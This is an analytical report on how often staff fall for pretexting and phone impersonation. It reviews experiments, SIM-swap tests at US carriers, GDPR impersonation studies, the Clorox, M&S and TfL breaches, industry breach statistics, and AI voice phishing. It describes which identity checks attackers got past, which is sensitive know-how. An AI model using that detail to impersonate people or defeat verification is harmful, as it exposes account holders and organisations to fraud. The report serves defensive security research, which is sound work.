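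Much larger trials of training have used email. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation over eight months. They found no statistically significant evidence that employees who had recently completed the annual security course failed less often. heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent* reports that failure rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between trained and untrained employees, and that few people paid attention to the training or finished it.

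This trial is strong evidence against assuming that staff who have completed training are resistant to deception. It does not refute the Twente result, because clicking a link is different from giving in to a live caller, and a short leaflet read the week before may work better than an annual course that employees click through.

In CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée recommends regular training that varies its approach and materials, because repeating the same message is ineffective and could even be counterproductive. If the benefit of training disappears after two weeks, as the Twente phone test suggests, an employer would need about 26 campaigns a year to maintain it, and employees might soon ignore them. None of these experiments tested such a schedule on phone calls.

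### What the caller asks for

The students at Irvine show how much a compliance rate depends on the request. Harris and colleagues wrote 27 scripts by combining three invented callers, each with three openings and three possible requests. Of 186 students, 58 gave the caller what they asked for, or 31%. The rates for the individual items were very different:

| Item requested | Students who gave it |
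|---|---|
| Email address | 33 of 44 (75%) |
| Postal address | 17 of 33 (52%) |
| IP address | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Licence plate number | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Social Security number | 1 of 58 (2%) |
| Driver's licence number | 0 of 17 (0%) |

The overall 31% thus depends largely on how often the callers asked for each item. Without the email addresses, it falls to 18%. Anyone can find those addresses in the campus directory, so many of the 58 students made no serious mistake. They seem to have been sensible about what to protect, even when they believed the caller.

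Half of the 80 role-play participants whom the bot asked for a Social Security number gave one, compared with 1 in 58 students. The students' numbers were their own, while the secretary's was fictitious. The students had also agreed to be scammed, which may have made them more careful, and the callers told different stories. But if people guard their own secrets better than someone else's, tests that ask people for their own data will make gatekeepers look safer than they are, because gatekeepers mostly protect other people's accounts.

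The story also has to fit the person who hears it. Only 6% of the students gave information to a caller who claimed to be from the parking office, compared with 44% for the registrar's office. Some of the students who got the parking call didn't have a car. The callers' requests also differed, but the more widely applicable stories still did better after Harris and colleagues adjusted for that difference.

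Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, found a similar pattern among people who did not know they were in a study. Over one week in 2017, an automatic dialler called 3,000 work numbers of staff and faculty at Arizona State University. A recorded message told recipients to press 1, and a second asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. Each of the ten versions of the call went to 300 numbers.

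The least successful version of the call was supposedly from the IRS and concerned an unclaimed tax return. In the most successful version, recipients were told that the university would withhold their pay, and their phones displayed "W-2 Administration", an invented internal department named after a US tax form. Tu and colleagues estimate that the first version fooled 1 recipient in 300 and the second fooled 31 in 300, excluding people who later said they had not been convinced.

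The paper singles out the spoofed caller ID as a key factor, but its evidence for the displayed name is weaker than that suggests. The payroll message fooled 31 people with the name and 21 without it, a difference that could be chance. The contrast between tax and payroll messages was clearer. A story about the listener's own employer seems to work better than a threat from a distant agency, which would put companies at greater risk if their staff directories and payroll dates are public.

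Less than three hours after the experiment's first call, the university's journalism school noticed the scam. It emailed a warning to its own staff and faculty but did not contact the university's help desk, which could have alerted everyone. The warning reached less than 2% of the people in the study.

### Comparing the rates

Security companies run similar tests for clients and publish some of the results. In Citadelo's *Case Study* (2025), testers posing as IT support called employees of an unnamed client from what appeared to be an internal number, and sent emails during the calls to support the story. Of 50 employees, 36% followed the instructions and ran a dangerous command, though the company had given similar training before. The figure is rounded up to 40% in the headline.

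The table below sets this test beside the others. All of them measure compliance, but they do not measure the same kind of compliance.

| Who was tested | What the caller asked for | Sample | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS employees, 2001 | Password change | 100 | 71% |
| IRS employees, 2004 | Username and password change | 100 | 35% |
| IRS employees, 2007 | Username and password change | 102 | 60% |
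| Twente researchers, by phone | Download and run a program | 48 | 46% unwarned, 9% one week after a warning, 55% two weeks after |
| Twente employees, in person | Office key | 118 | 62.5% unwarned, 37% warned |
| Irvine students, all forewarned | One piece of personal information | 186 | 31%, from 0% to 75% by item |
| Arizona State staff and faculty | Last four digits of Social Security number | 3,000 phone numbers | 5% of numbers |
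| Online participants playing a secretary | Phone number, login details or Social Security number | 240 | 77% with the weakest instructions, 33% with the strongest |
| Employees of a security company's client, 2025 | Run a dangerous command | 50 | 36% |

The Arizona figure looks low mainly because it is a share of all the phone numbers called, and most calls reached voicemail. In all, 148 recipients entered at least one digit, which is 5% of the 3,000 phone numbers but 58% of the 256 people who pressed 1 to continue. The rate among people who heard the message must lie between these two figures. Even the 148 is uncertain, because Tu and colleagues deliberately did not record the digits and some people said they had entered false ones.

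Harris and colleagues, by contrast, counted only the Irvine students who answered the phone, and dropped 48 volunteers who did not pick up after five attempts. They also scored a call as a failure if the student's questions forced the caller too far from the script. A real pretexter would have improvised an answer and might have succeeded in some of these calls.

Commercial figures can be even harder to interpret. Computer Weekly's *More than one in 10 employees fall for social engineering attacks* reports on tests by the security company Positive Technologies, in which 17% of more than 3,300 emails got the recipient to do something dangerous. The headline refers to employees, but the 17% is a share of emails, and the two shares may differ if some employees received several emails.

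Citadelo reports that it tested 50 people. With a sample that small, even if it had been drawn at random from a large workforce, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. The client supplied the list, and Citadelo does not explain how the names were chosen. Companies that sell security tests and training also have a reason to publish their most alarming cases, so the published results probably do not represent all their clients.

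The table suggests that a live caller with a suitable story usually got roughly a third to two-thirds of unwarned employees to comply with a request for something that mattered. The rate can also fall outside that range, as it did in 2001 (71%) and after a fresh warning (9%). An average of all the rows would be meaningless because it would depend on which requests and denominators were included.

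### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Like the US healthcare trial, most of the large recent tests use email. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* covers a simulation aimed at 7,044 accounts at a German university hospital. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) covers a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees in 20 organisations. Email tests are easier to run at this scale because a computer can send thousands of messages and record every click, while phone tests have traditionally needed a person for every conversation. Voice bots like the one in the role-play remove that need, so larger phone tests should now be affordable.

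In the largest recent phone study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call, with AI or human voices, and asked how they would respond, instead of calling them. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The rate was as high as 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress, and much lower for messages about a bank card or an email account.

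These answers do not reliably predict how employees would act. The Dutch survey of academics showed that people can badly underestimate how readily they would comply, so the 16.5% may be too low. But according to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the study, the figure also includes people who were merely unsure, which pushes it up. The survey does not show which error is larger.

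The participants also tended to call any voice artificial, which explains a good deal of their high score on AI voices. They identified AI voices correctly about 70% of the time, but real human voices only 24% to 46% of the time.

### Legitimate callers

The same ambiguity affects the experiments on warnings. A leaflet that cut compliance from 46% to 9% may have taught people to recognise a bad request, or it may only have made them refuse more requests of every kind. The Twente phone test doesn't show which happened, because no genuine IT technician called the same people. The tests at Irvine and Arizona State, like the IRS tests, used only pretexts.

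Figueiredo and colleagues also had each participant take two harmless calls, one from a courier who needed public information to deliver a package and one from a company interested in a partnership. Comparing the three calls could show whether stronger warnings also made people less helpful to honest callers. The headline results cover only the malicious call, so the fall from 77% to 33% does not measure any change in how participants treated honest callers.

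An employer could measure both how often staff give in to fake calls and how often they refuse real ones by having its real help desk make some routine calls during the same weeks as the test calls. For each kind of call, it would count how many employees cooperated, refused, or checked first through a published number. Checking should count as a success for both kinds. A test that records only compliance gives no extra credit for checking, though that was the advice printed on the card holder at Twente.

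For some requests, false refusals are not a concern. An employee who followed the IRS password rule would have refused even a genuine help-desk technician, without having to judge the caller. A help desk cannot rely on such a simple rule, because it has to reset passwords for people who really have lost access.

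## How well did staff do when checking identity was their job?

Mobile carriers have the same problem as help desks. When a customer loses a phone or breaks a SIM card, the carrier has to move the number to a new card, and it may have no way to text the customer a code. A criminal who persuades a carrier to make that change, called a SIM swap, receives the victim's calls and texts, including login codes for other accounts.

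Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, tested how well five US carriers guarded against unauthorized SIM swaps. The Princeton researchers created 10 identities and opened a prepaid account for each at AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon, Tracfone and US Mobile, 50 in all. They used every account for at least a week to build up a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service, said their SIM seemed faulty because service kept cutting out, and asked to move the number to a new card they had with them.

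The assistants acted as if they knew only the customer's name and phone number. When a clerk asked for anything else, they said they had forgotten it or gave a wrong answer. They did not fake the caller ID or ask for a supervisor. The number moved to the new card in 39 of the 50 cases, which the researchers confirmed each time by putting the card in another phone and making test calls.

| Carrier | Successful swaps, of 10 | What got the caller through |
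|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No correct answer |
| US Mobile | 3 | No correct answer |

### One right answer was enough

At the four carriers that used PINs or passwords, clerks always asked for that first and tried another check if the caller could not give it. T-Mobile's clerks asked for the same things in the same order in all ten calls: the PIN, a one-time code, then a recently dialled number. The caller failed the first two checks, but clerks accepted the answer to the third despite those failures. No successful caller at any carrier had to pass more than one check.

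Alternative checks help honest customers who forget their PINs. As an invented example, suppose a carrier has three independent checks, and that an honest customer passes each one 80% of the time and a pretexter 10% of the time. If callers must pass all three, only one pretexter in a thousand gets through, but about half of honest customers fail. If passing any one is enough, 99% of honest customers succeed, but so do 27% of pretexters. The real carriers did worse because some of their checks hardly obstructed pretexters.

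Two of the checks, on the last payment and on recent calls, relied on facts a stranger could create. Most of the carriers let anyone add credit to an account without proving their identity. A pretexter could buy a refill card in a shop, use it on the victim's account, and then phone the carrier and describe the last payment. The pretexter could also trick the victim into ringing a particular number. T-Mobile required only the last four digits of one number the customer had dialled, and Verizon required two full numbers. On four occasions clerks also accepted details of incoming calls, which a pretexter can produce by ringing the victim.

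Checking a caller's answer against the company's own records works as external verification only if the caller does not control what goes into them. Here, a stranger could write the entry and then quote it back.

Lee and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what real attackers could achieve, because the callers were poorly informed and used no persuasion. That is convincing for Tracfone and US Mobile, where nearly all the questions came from public records, such as a street address, and the assistants did not look up the answers. It is less certain for the 21 swaps that relied on recent calls, because the same assistant played both attacker and victim, so Lee and colleagues had to assume that a real victim would be tricked into calling the number.

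### The clerk's failure and the procedure's

In 30 of the 39 swaps, the clerk asked for proof and received a correct answer of a kind the carrier accepted. A more suspicious or better-trained clerk would probably have made the same decision. These 30 swaps are evidence about the carriers' procedures, but they are almost no evidence of how well the clerks judged people.

In the other nine cases, six at Tracfone and three at US Mobile, clerks moved the number even though the caller had never given a correct answer. Some clerks forgot to ask. They made a mistake, but they could complete the swap only because the computer system did not require a passed check before changing the account. Lee and colleagues inferred this from the outcome without inspecting the systems, though it is hard to see how else the swaps could have gone through. A carrier that relies on clerks to remember the check will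 get some swaps like these however good its written procedure is, which is the basic argument for enforcing checks in software.

Some clerks gave away the answers. One at AT&T revealed the month of the last payment, let the caller guess the day several times, and said whether each guess was getting closer. At US Mobile, the researchers recorded clerks disclosing all or part of a customer's billing address or email address eight times. The clerks presumably meant to help a forgetful customer. They could give these hints because their screens showed the answers before the caller had proved their identity, and Lee and colleagues recommend hiding account details until the caller has done so.

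The three largest carriers let every caller through, a worse result than in any of the IRS tests, where checking callers was not part of the employees' job. Most of the carrier clerks were following a rule when they complied, whereas IRS employees had to break one, so the worse result does not mean the clerks were more gullible.

### Prepaid accounts in 2019

The study's overall success rate was 78%. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, began writing new rules in 2021, its acting chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, cited the study as evidence that four in five SIM swaps attempted in the country succeed. Lee and colleagues reproduce the remark on their website, but their experiment can't support it. They made the same number of calls to each carrier regardless of its size, and they tested only prepaid accounts, which made up 21% of US wireless connections at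 the time, because opening one requires no credit check.

Clerks at the same carrier mostly used the same checks, so the tenth call to T-Mobile added little to the first nine. The 50 calls are therefore closer to a sample of five procedures than to 50 independent decisions, and two more or two fewer weak procedures would have changed the total a great deal.

In December 2019 the researchers also called AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon about one postpaid account each, using their own identities. They concluded, very tentatively, that some carriers might protect postpaid customers better than prepaid ones. If so, the weaker checks mainly affected people with low incomes or poor credit, since carriers often market prepaid plans to them.

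In 2019, Tracfone and US Mobile still accepted easily found biographical details from callers who wanted to take over a number, although FCC rules had for over a decade barred carriers from relying on such details when a customer asked for call records. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call logs to identify customers. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules that require carriers to authenticate customers more securely, citing the study more than 50 times. The 39 swaps therefore show how the carriers' procedures worked in 2019 and are a poor estimate of what a caller would achieve now.

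Better questions on the phone also don't stop an attacker who already has an employee's login. The security journalist Krebs (2026), in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, describes a SIM-swapping group that, according to prosecutors, stole carrier employees' logins by voice and text-message phishing. The group could then redirect numbers without persuading a clerk to do it.

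### Asking for someone else's data

European privacy law gave researchers a way to test gatekeepers who have more time. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and can ask for more proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about the requester. Staff don't have to decide while a caller waits, but one mistake may release a person's whole file.

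For *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur wrote to more than 150 organisations in the name of his fiancée and co-author, Casey Knerr, with her consent, to request her data. Of the 83 that held data about her, 24% released some without verifying who had asked. Another 16% wanted proof that would have been easy to forge, which Pavur did not supply, and 39% demanded strong identification. Most of the others ignored the request. A few said they had deleted her data, a mistake that is neither a false acceptance nor a false refusal. Pavur received material ranging from public records to account passwords and Knerr's Social Security number.

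Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019) took a more aggressive approach in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"*. They impersonated people to 55 organisations in finance, retail, entertainment and other fields, using forged documents and information from social media. Fifteen organisations (27%) gave them full access to the person's data, which in some cases included financial transactions and location history.

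The two similar rates come from different kinds of attempt. Pavur got his 24% without forging anything. He would have reached 40% if he had forged the weaker documents and every organisation that asked for them had accepted them. The gap between a quarter here and 78% at the carriers also doesn't measure how much better privacy staff are than phone clerks, because many organisations stopped Pavur by asking for an identity document, which stops a forger only if the organisation can recognise a fake.

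Di Martino and colleagues returned to 40 organisations after giving them two years to improve, and reported the results in *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR "Right of Access" Policies* (2022). They found that 53% of those that had been vulnerable had not corrected their policy, and 27% of those that had resisted the first time now had a potentially weaker one. A procedure that passes one test can evidently get worse, just as the effect of a warning on staff can fade, so a single result is an unreliable guide to how an organisation will do later.

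Police requests for data offer pretexters a similar opening. Technology companies sometimes give the police a user's details without a court order when someone's life is in danger. Krebs describes hackers who sold fraudulent "emergency data requests", sent from hijacked police and government email accounts. Checking that such a request came from a real police address won't expose the fraud, because the address doesn't show who was using the account. Ringing the police force on a published number would be a better check, but the claim that a life is in danger discourages the clerk from taking the time.

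### What happened at Clorox

In the experiments, researchers knew what every caller had said and which checks the caller had failed, but accounts of real attacks usually come from someone with an interest in how the attack is described. Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, has published unusually detailed allegations because it is suing Cognizant, the contractor that had run its IT help desk for over a decade. Clorox is seeking $380 million over a cyberattack in August 2023 that halted manufacturing and emptied shop shelves.

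Clorox says it told Cognizant never to reset anyone's login without verifying who they were. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, from January 2023 agents were supposed to send callers to MyID, a tool for verifying themselves and resetting their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, agents had to ask callers for their username and their manager's name. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) adds that after any reset, the agent had to email both the employee and the manager.

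According to The Record's summary of the complaint, a caller posing as an employee asked on 11 August 2023 for a new password for Okta, the service through which staff logged in. The agent told the caller to connect to the company's private network first, but the caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both passwords. The caller then said that Microsoft's multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, was not working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls the same day, the caller got the desk to reset the multi-factor authentication and the Okta password again, and to change the phone number that received the employee's login codes. The attackers later used the same method on the account of an IT security employee, which had wider access.

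Clorox alleges that the agent never verified the caller and never sent the emails. In one recording, the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent offers to provide one. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the lawsuit contains three partial transcripts. Clorox chose these excerpts, so the full recordings might show more. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it "reasonably performed", and that Clorox's own security was inept.

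In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). According to the law firm Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, the court found that the allegations could amount to gross negligence if true, because it treated resetting logins as a critical security function rather than a low-level administrative task. Clorox still has to prove the allegations.

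If Clorox's allegations are true, this failure resembled the nine unauthenticated SIM swaps: a procedure existed, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. Clorox claims, according to CPO Magazine, that Cognizant's internal notes marked help-desk staff as "educated" on the new process in February 2023, six months before the calls. Such a record shows that the training was delivered, but little about how an agent will handle a caller.

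Following the procedure might not have been enough, though. Security Boulevard names the attacker as Scattered Spider, and the FBI has described how that group finds out what a help desk asks for and collects the answers before requesting a reset. A manager's name and a username are not hard to find. According to CPO Magazine, the fallback had the desk collect the name of a manager "to confirm with". The check would have been much stronger if agents had to contact that manager than if they only had to hear the right name.

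The emails might also have helped. The attacker might have intercepted the employee's copy, but the manager's copy would have gone to someone who could ask the employee about it. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, and a manager who read the message promptly could have shortened that time. Even without these checks, the help desk's records would have shown that one employee had needed the same resets twice in a day, which an agent can notice without being able to tell when a caller is lying.

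### Marks & Spencer and Transport for London

In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), told MPs that attackers first got into the company's systems on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation" that also involved a third party. He said they "appeared as an individual, with their details" rather than simply turning up and asking for a new password. M&S noticed them two days later, and estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

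Norman did not say whom the attackers deceived, what that person was supposed to check, or whether they checked it. A caller with the right details might have passed every question in the procedure, as at T-Mobile, or an agent might have skipped the questions, as Clorox alleges Cognizant's agents did. The word "sophisticated" does not settle which happened, because a company explaining a loss to Parliament has reason to stress the attackers' skill. Clorox, which is suing Cognizant, has the opposite incentive. The FBI also describes it as routine for Scattered Spider to arrive with an employee's details.

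Norman also pointed out that M&S had 50,000 people working on its systems and that an attacker "has only to be lucky once". That fairly describes the risk from stolen passwords, since any of the 50,000 might have one stolen. It fits pretexting less well, because presumably only a small share of them could reset a colleague's login, and a company can decide how many have that power and what they must do before using it.

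Nobody had been convicted over the M&S attack by the summer of 2026, as far as published reports of the related cases show. *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) reported that British police had arrested four people in connection with the attacks on M&S, Harrods and the Co-op. Two of the people Krebs identified as arrested in that investigation pleaded guilty in June 2026, but to an earlier attack on Transport for London, which runs the capital's public transport.

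Poireault reports in *'Selfish Bravado' Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (2026) that a judge sentenced the two men in that case to five and a half years each in July. They had obtained partial logins for TfL employees from criminal marketplaces and then, in August 2024, asked for a reset of the second proof of identity. A senior National Crime Agency officer said that "it took multiple attempts" to get the reset.

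So TfL's defences apparently held more than once before they failed. The officer did not say how many attempts there were or why the earlier ones failed, and some may have failed for reasons other than staff alertness. But persistence worked, as it did for the callers at the mobile carriers, who could fail one question and move on to the next. Lee and colleagues recommend that carriers respond to failed checks, for instance by delaying the swap for 24 hours and notifying the customer. Help desks could make a second call harder than the first in the same way, provided that whoever answers can see there was an earlier call.

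After the attack, TfL required more than 27,000 employees to reset their passwords in person. This stops a pretexter who has only a voice and a list of facts, but it is slow and expensive, and few organisations would require it for every forgotten password. The National Crime Agency says the attack cost TfL £29 million in losses and recovery, and TfL says it lost a further £10 million in income.

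### Why attacks do not give a failure rate

Cases like these can show exactly where a check failed. The Clorox complaint identifies the questions that the agent allegedly did not ask, which no survey of breaches could do. But like breach statistics, these cases omit nearly all the callers whom staff turned away, so they cannot show how often checks fail. TfL's earlier refusals became known only because a later attempt succeeded, the police investigated, and an officer happened to mention them.

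A longer list of victims would not show how well help desks check identity. According to Krebs, US prosecutors allege that Scattered Spider members carried out 120 network intrusions involving 47 US organisations between May 2022 and September 2025. Some of the group's intrusions began with text-message phishing rather than a call to a help desk. The attackers also choose whom to call, and may prefer organisations whose checks they know to be weak, so even a complete count of their calls would be a poor guide to how an ordinary help desk performs.

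## How common is pretexting, and has AI made it harder to spot?

Verizon's annual breach report is the closest thing to a running count of pretexting. It pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate breaches. It is a poor guide to trends because Verizon's definition of pretexting and its mix of contributors both change from year to year.

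### What Verizon counts

In the 2023 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, pretexting mostly meant business email compromise (BEC), a fraud in which criminals enter an existing email thread and ask for something routine, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. *Social Engineering*, a chapter in that edition, traced 98% of social engineering incidents to email. In its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), Verizon told readers to treat pretexting largely as "a stand-in for BEC".

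By 2026, Verizon had shifted its emphasis to whether the criminal converses with the victim. A phisher sends a message and waits for someone to act on it, whereas a pretexter exchanges messages or talks with the victim by phone, text or email. Voice phishing, the common name for this kind of phone fraud, therefore counts as pretexting, as does the later stage of an email fraud, once the criminal starts answering the victim. A fake email from a chief executive asking an accountant to pay an invoice would start as phishing and become pretexting once the criminal answered the accountant's reply.

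The test calls to IRS staff and mobile carriers fit the 2026 description well. The 2023 figures mostly cover people who received a plausible email about a payment, so a help desk can learn little from them about its callers.

The table gives the shares of social engineering incidents in three editions. The 2025 incident count comes from Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), and the two percentages for that year come from the security company DomainTools.

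| Edition | Social engineering incidents | Involving pretexting | Involving phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,700 | more than 50% | 44% |
| 2024 | 3,661 | more than 40% | 31% |
| 2025 | 4,009 | 30% | 57% |

Pretexting's share of social engineering incidents fell between the 2023 and 2024 editions of Verizon's report, just as criminals were getting good AI tools. The fall was at least partly due to a change in the data, because the 2024 social engineering category also included many extortion cases from one large campaign that exploited a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit. Pretexting made up about 5% of all incidents in both editions, while the total number of incidents grew from roughly 17,000 to more than 30,000.

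Espionage was a motive in 52% of the social engineering breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition, up from 5% the year before. Verizon thinks the rise was probably because it had become better at assessing data on state-sponsored groups, and doubts that attackers had changed that much. The figure fell to 25% in the 2026 edition.

Verizon's 6% for 2026 measures something different, the share of all breaches that began with pretexting. Phishing began 16%. Verizon says in one place that the pretexting share was about the same as the previous year's, within statistical error, and in another it describes a substantial increase. It started listing pretexting among the ways into a company because a significant number of high-profile ransomware attacks had begun that way. Those attacks are a good reason to track pretexting, but they don't show whether it had become more common.

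The 6% also leaves out much of what Verizon calls pretexting. If an accountant pays a criminal's invoice without disclosing any data, the fraud is not a breach. This may be why pretexting was more common than phishing among the incidents in the 2023 edition but less common among the breaches.

A shift away from email is easier to see. In the 2026 edition, 41% of social engineering breaches involved a channel other than email, and phones and social media made up about a quarter of the channels in social engineering incidents.

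### The 2% click rate

Verizon also collects results from companies that send their own staff simulated attacks. The median click rate was 1.4% for email and close to 2% for phone-based methods, which Verizon reports as a 40% increase. The gap is 0.6 percentage points, and the comparison uses 8,395 email campaigns but only 35 phone-based ones. Verizon notes the small sample and says it struggled to find companies that run phone-based simulations. Keepnet, a vendor with its own voice and text simulation data, was one contributor, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

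The 2% is far lower than the third to two-thirds of unwarned staff who typically gave way to a live caller, but it doesn't measure how often employees give way once they are talking to a pretexter. The phone-based group mixes voice calls with text messages and with emails that ask the reader to ring a number, so some of it is closer to ordinary phishing. People who never picked up or never read the text also presumably count as having resisted, much like the unanswered calls at Arizona State.

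### What IBM and the FTC add

The 2026 edition of IBM's sponsored yearly study of breach costs covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled*, 2026). According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), attackers used social engineering such as impersonating help-desk staff in 13% of attacks, at an average cost of $5.23 million.

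This category differs from pretexting. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* shows that it includes "MFA fatigue", in which criminals send an employee login prompts until the employee approves one, without needing a story. IBM puts voice and text-message phishing in a separate category, which made up 17% of attacks and had an average cost of $5.29 million. It is unclear which of the two categories IBM would use for a caller who poses as an employee to the help desk, as at Clorox.

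The $5.23 million is about 5% above IBM's overall average of $4.99 million. (The $6 million in Security Management's headline is IBM's average for breaches in which the attackers used AI.) But the cost of a breach depends mostly on what the attackers could reach and how long they stayed, and very little on how hard it was to spot the pretext in the first call.

The FTC's figures cover consumers, who are gatekeepers of their own money. In 2025 the FTC received over 1 million reports of impostor scams, with losses of more than $3.5 billion. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* (2026) says these losses had nearly tripled since 2020. Some of the most costly scams began with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and ended with victims moving their money to "protect" it.

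*Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) reports losses of $1 billion to business impersonators and $920 million to government impersonators. Most of the reported scams caused no financial loss, so the FTC, unlike Verizon and IBM, hears about many failed attempts. It still can't work out a success rate, because people who lose their savings have much more reason to report a scam than people who hang up on a fake bank.

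### The missing denominator

Suppose a group of companies suffers 1,000 breaches in a year, 100 of them through pretexting. In a breach report, pretexting would account for 10% of breaches whether those 100 successes came from 200 attempts or 20,000.

| | Few attempts | Many attempts | Still more attempts, better staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Successes | 100 | 100 | 120 |
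| Share of attempts that succeed | 50% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Other breaches | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Pretexting's share of all breaches | 10% | 10% | 12% |

In the first case, staff let in half of the pretexters, and in the second they stop 199 out of 200. In the third, they do even better, but attempts have doubled and pretexting's share of breaches rises. Someone who read only the breach report would probably conclude that staff were getting worse.

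In general, if pretexters make n attempts and succeed at a rate s, and there are B breaches of other kinds, pretexting's share of breaches is ns ÷ (ns + B). A human baseline depends on s, which can't be calculated from the share without knowing both n and B. The share also changes when B does, even if n and s stay the same.

Failed attempts are the largest gap in the data. Verizon has data on 3.7 billion malicious emails, but security filters blocked them before any employee had to judge them. About 80% were plain phishing, 5% tried to get the recipient to call back and 3% were attempts at business email compromise. When people do judge an attempt, most of their refusals go unrecorded. Verizon found in 2024 that only a little over 20% of staff reported the message in simulated phishing campaigns, even though companies want them to.

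Many successes are missing too, because some companies never discover how an intruder got in and others keep quiet about it. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports an FTC estimate that fraud of all kinds may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, some 16 times the just over $12 billion in losses that people reported that year. Because so many losses may go unreported, part of the growth in reported losses could come from an increase in reporting.

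None of these sources includes the number of legitimate requests that staff refused, so the staff in the table's middle column may have turned away 19,900 pretexters by refusing nearly everyone.

### Whether AI is behind more of the successes

IBM reports that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, 56% more than a year earlier, and that these breaches cost $6 million on average. Security Management adds that 45% of attacks involved AI-generated social engineering. To fit IBM's other numbers, the 45% must be a share of the AI-enabled attacks, which would mean that about 11% of malicious breaches involved AI-generated social engineering.

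A company can report that attackers used AI only if it found out, and a fluent email or a calm voice is weak evidence of whether they did. The $6 million is also hard to attribute to AI, because IBM found these attacks concentrated in financial services and energy, and breaches in financial services cost $6.3 million on average. Attackers who use AI may simply be choosing targets where breaches cost more. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that the average cost of a breach in Britain fell to £3.13 million in the same period.

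Verizon has been more sceptical about AI's effect. In 2025 it noted that attackers were spending more and more time winning victims' trust, but thought the trend had gone on too long for AI to explain all of it. For the 2026 edition it worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on data about 793 users Anthropic had acted against for malicious activity. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods these users had sought Claude's help with. Yet phishing's share of breaches had barely changed in years, and Verizon suggests that AI help may not be making phishing more successful against organisations.

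That inference is hard to support without knowing how many phishing attempts were made. Phishing stayed at 16% of breaches while the exploitation of software flaws rose from 20% to 31%, and AI may well have contributed to that rise. If other kinds of breaches multiply, phishing has to multiply too just to keep its share. The share would also stay flat if criminals sent twice as many messages and each was half as likely to work. Verizon qualifies its suggestion with a "maybe" and adds that AI could have made fraud against individuals more successful without this showing up in its data.

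Verizon's 2026 dataset covers October 2024 to November 2025, so it includes no attacks made with AI models released since then.

### Telling an artificial voice from a real one

Experiments avoid the denominator problem because the researchers know how many voices people heard. Participants in the survey by Heiding and colleagues correctly identified about 70% of AI voices and 24% to 46% of human ones. If half the voices had been human, their overall accuracy would have been between 47% and 58%. That is close to the 54% accuracy for telling lies from truths, so people seem to be about equally bad at the two tasks.

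People who judge statements lean towards "true", but these listeners leaned towards "artificial". The question may have caused this by making them think about AI. A technician at the start of an ordinary call has no such prompt and would probably label far fewer voices artificial, catching fewer AI callers but also wrongly suspecting fewer humans.

Being able to recognize every AI voice would only partly solve the technician's problem. Refusing all artificial voices would not stop a criminal who calls using their own voice, and it would turn away an employee who cannot speak and uses a synthetic voice to ask for a reset.

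A cloned voice, which imitates a particular person, is much more dangerous when the gatekeeper knows that person. A technician at an outsourced help desk has usually never heard Marta Lind, so a good copy of her voice is no better evidence of who is calling than any other voice would be. But a colleague in accounts might reasonably have treated her familiar voice as proof of identity, and in a small firm it may have been the only check anyone made. Cloning removes most of the value of that check.

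### Which older results AI weakens

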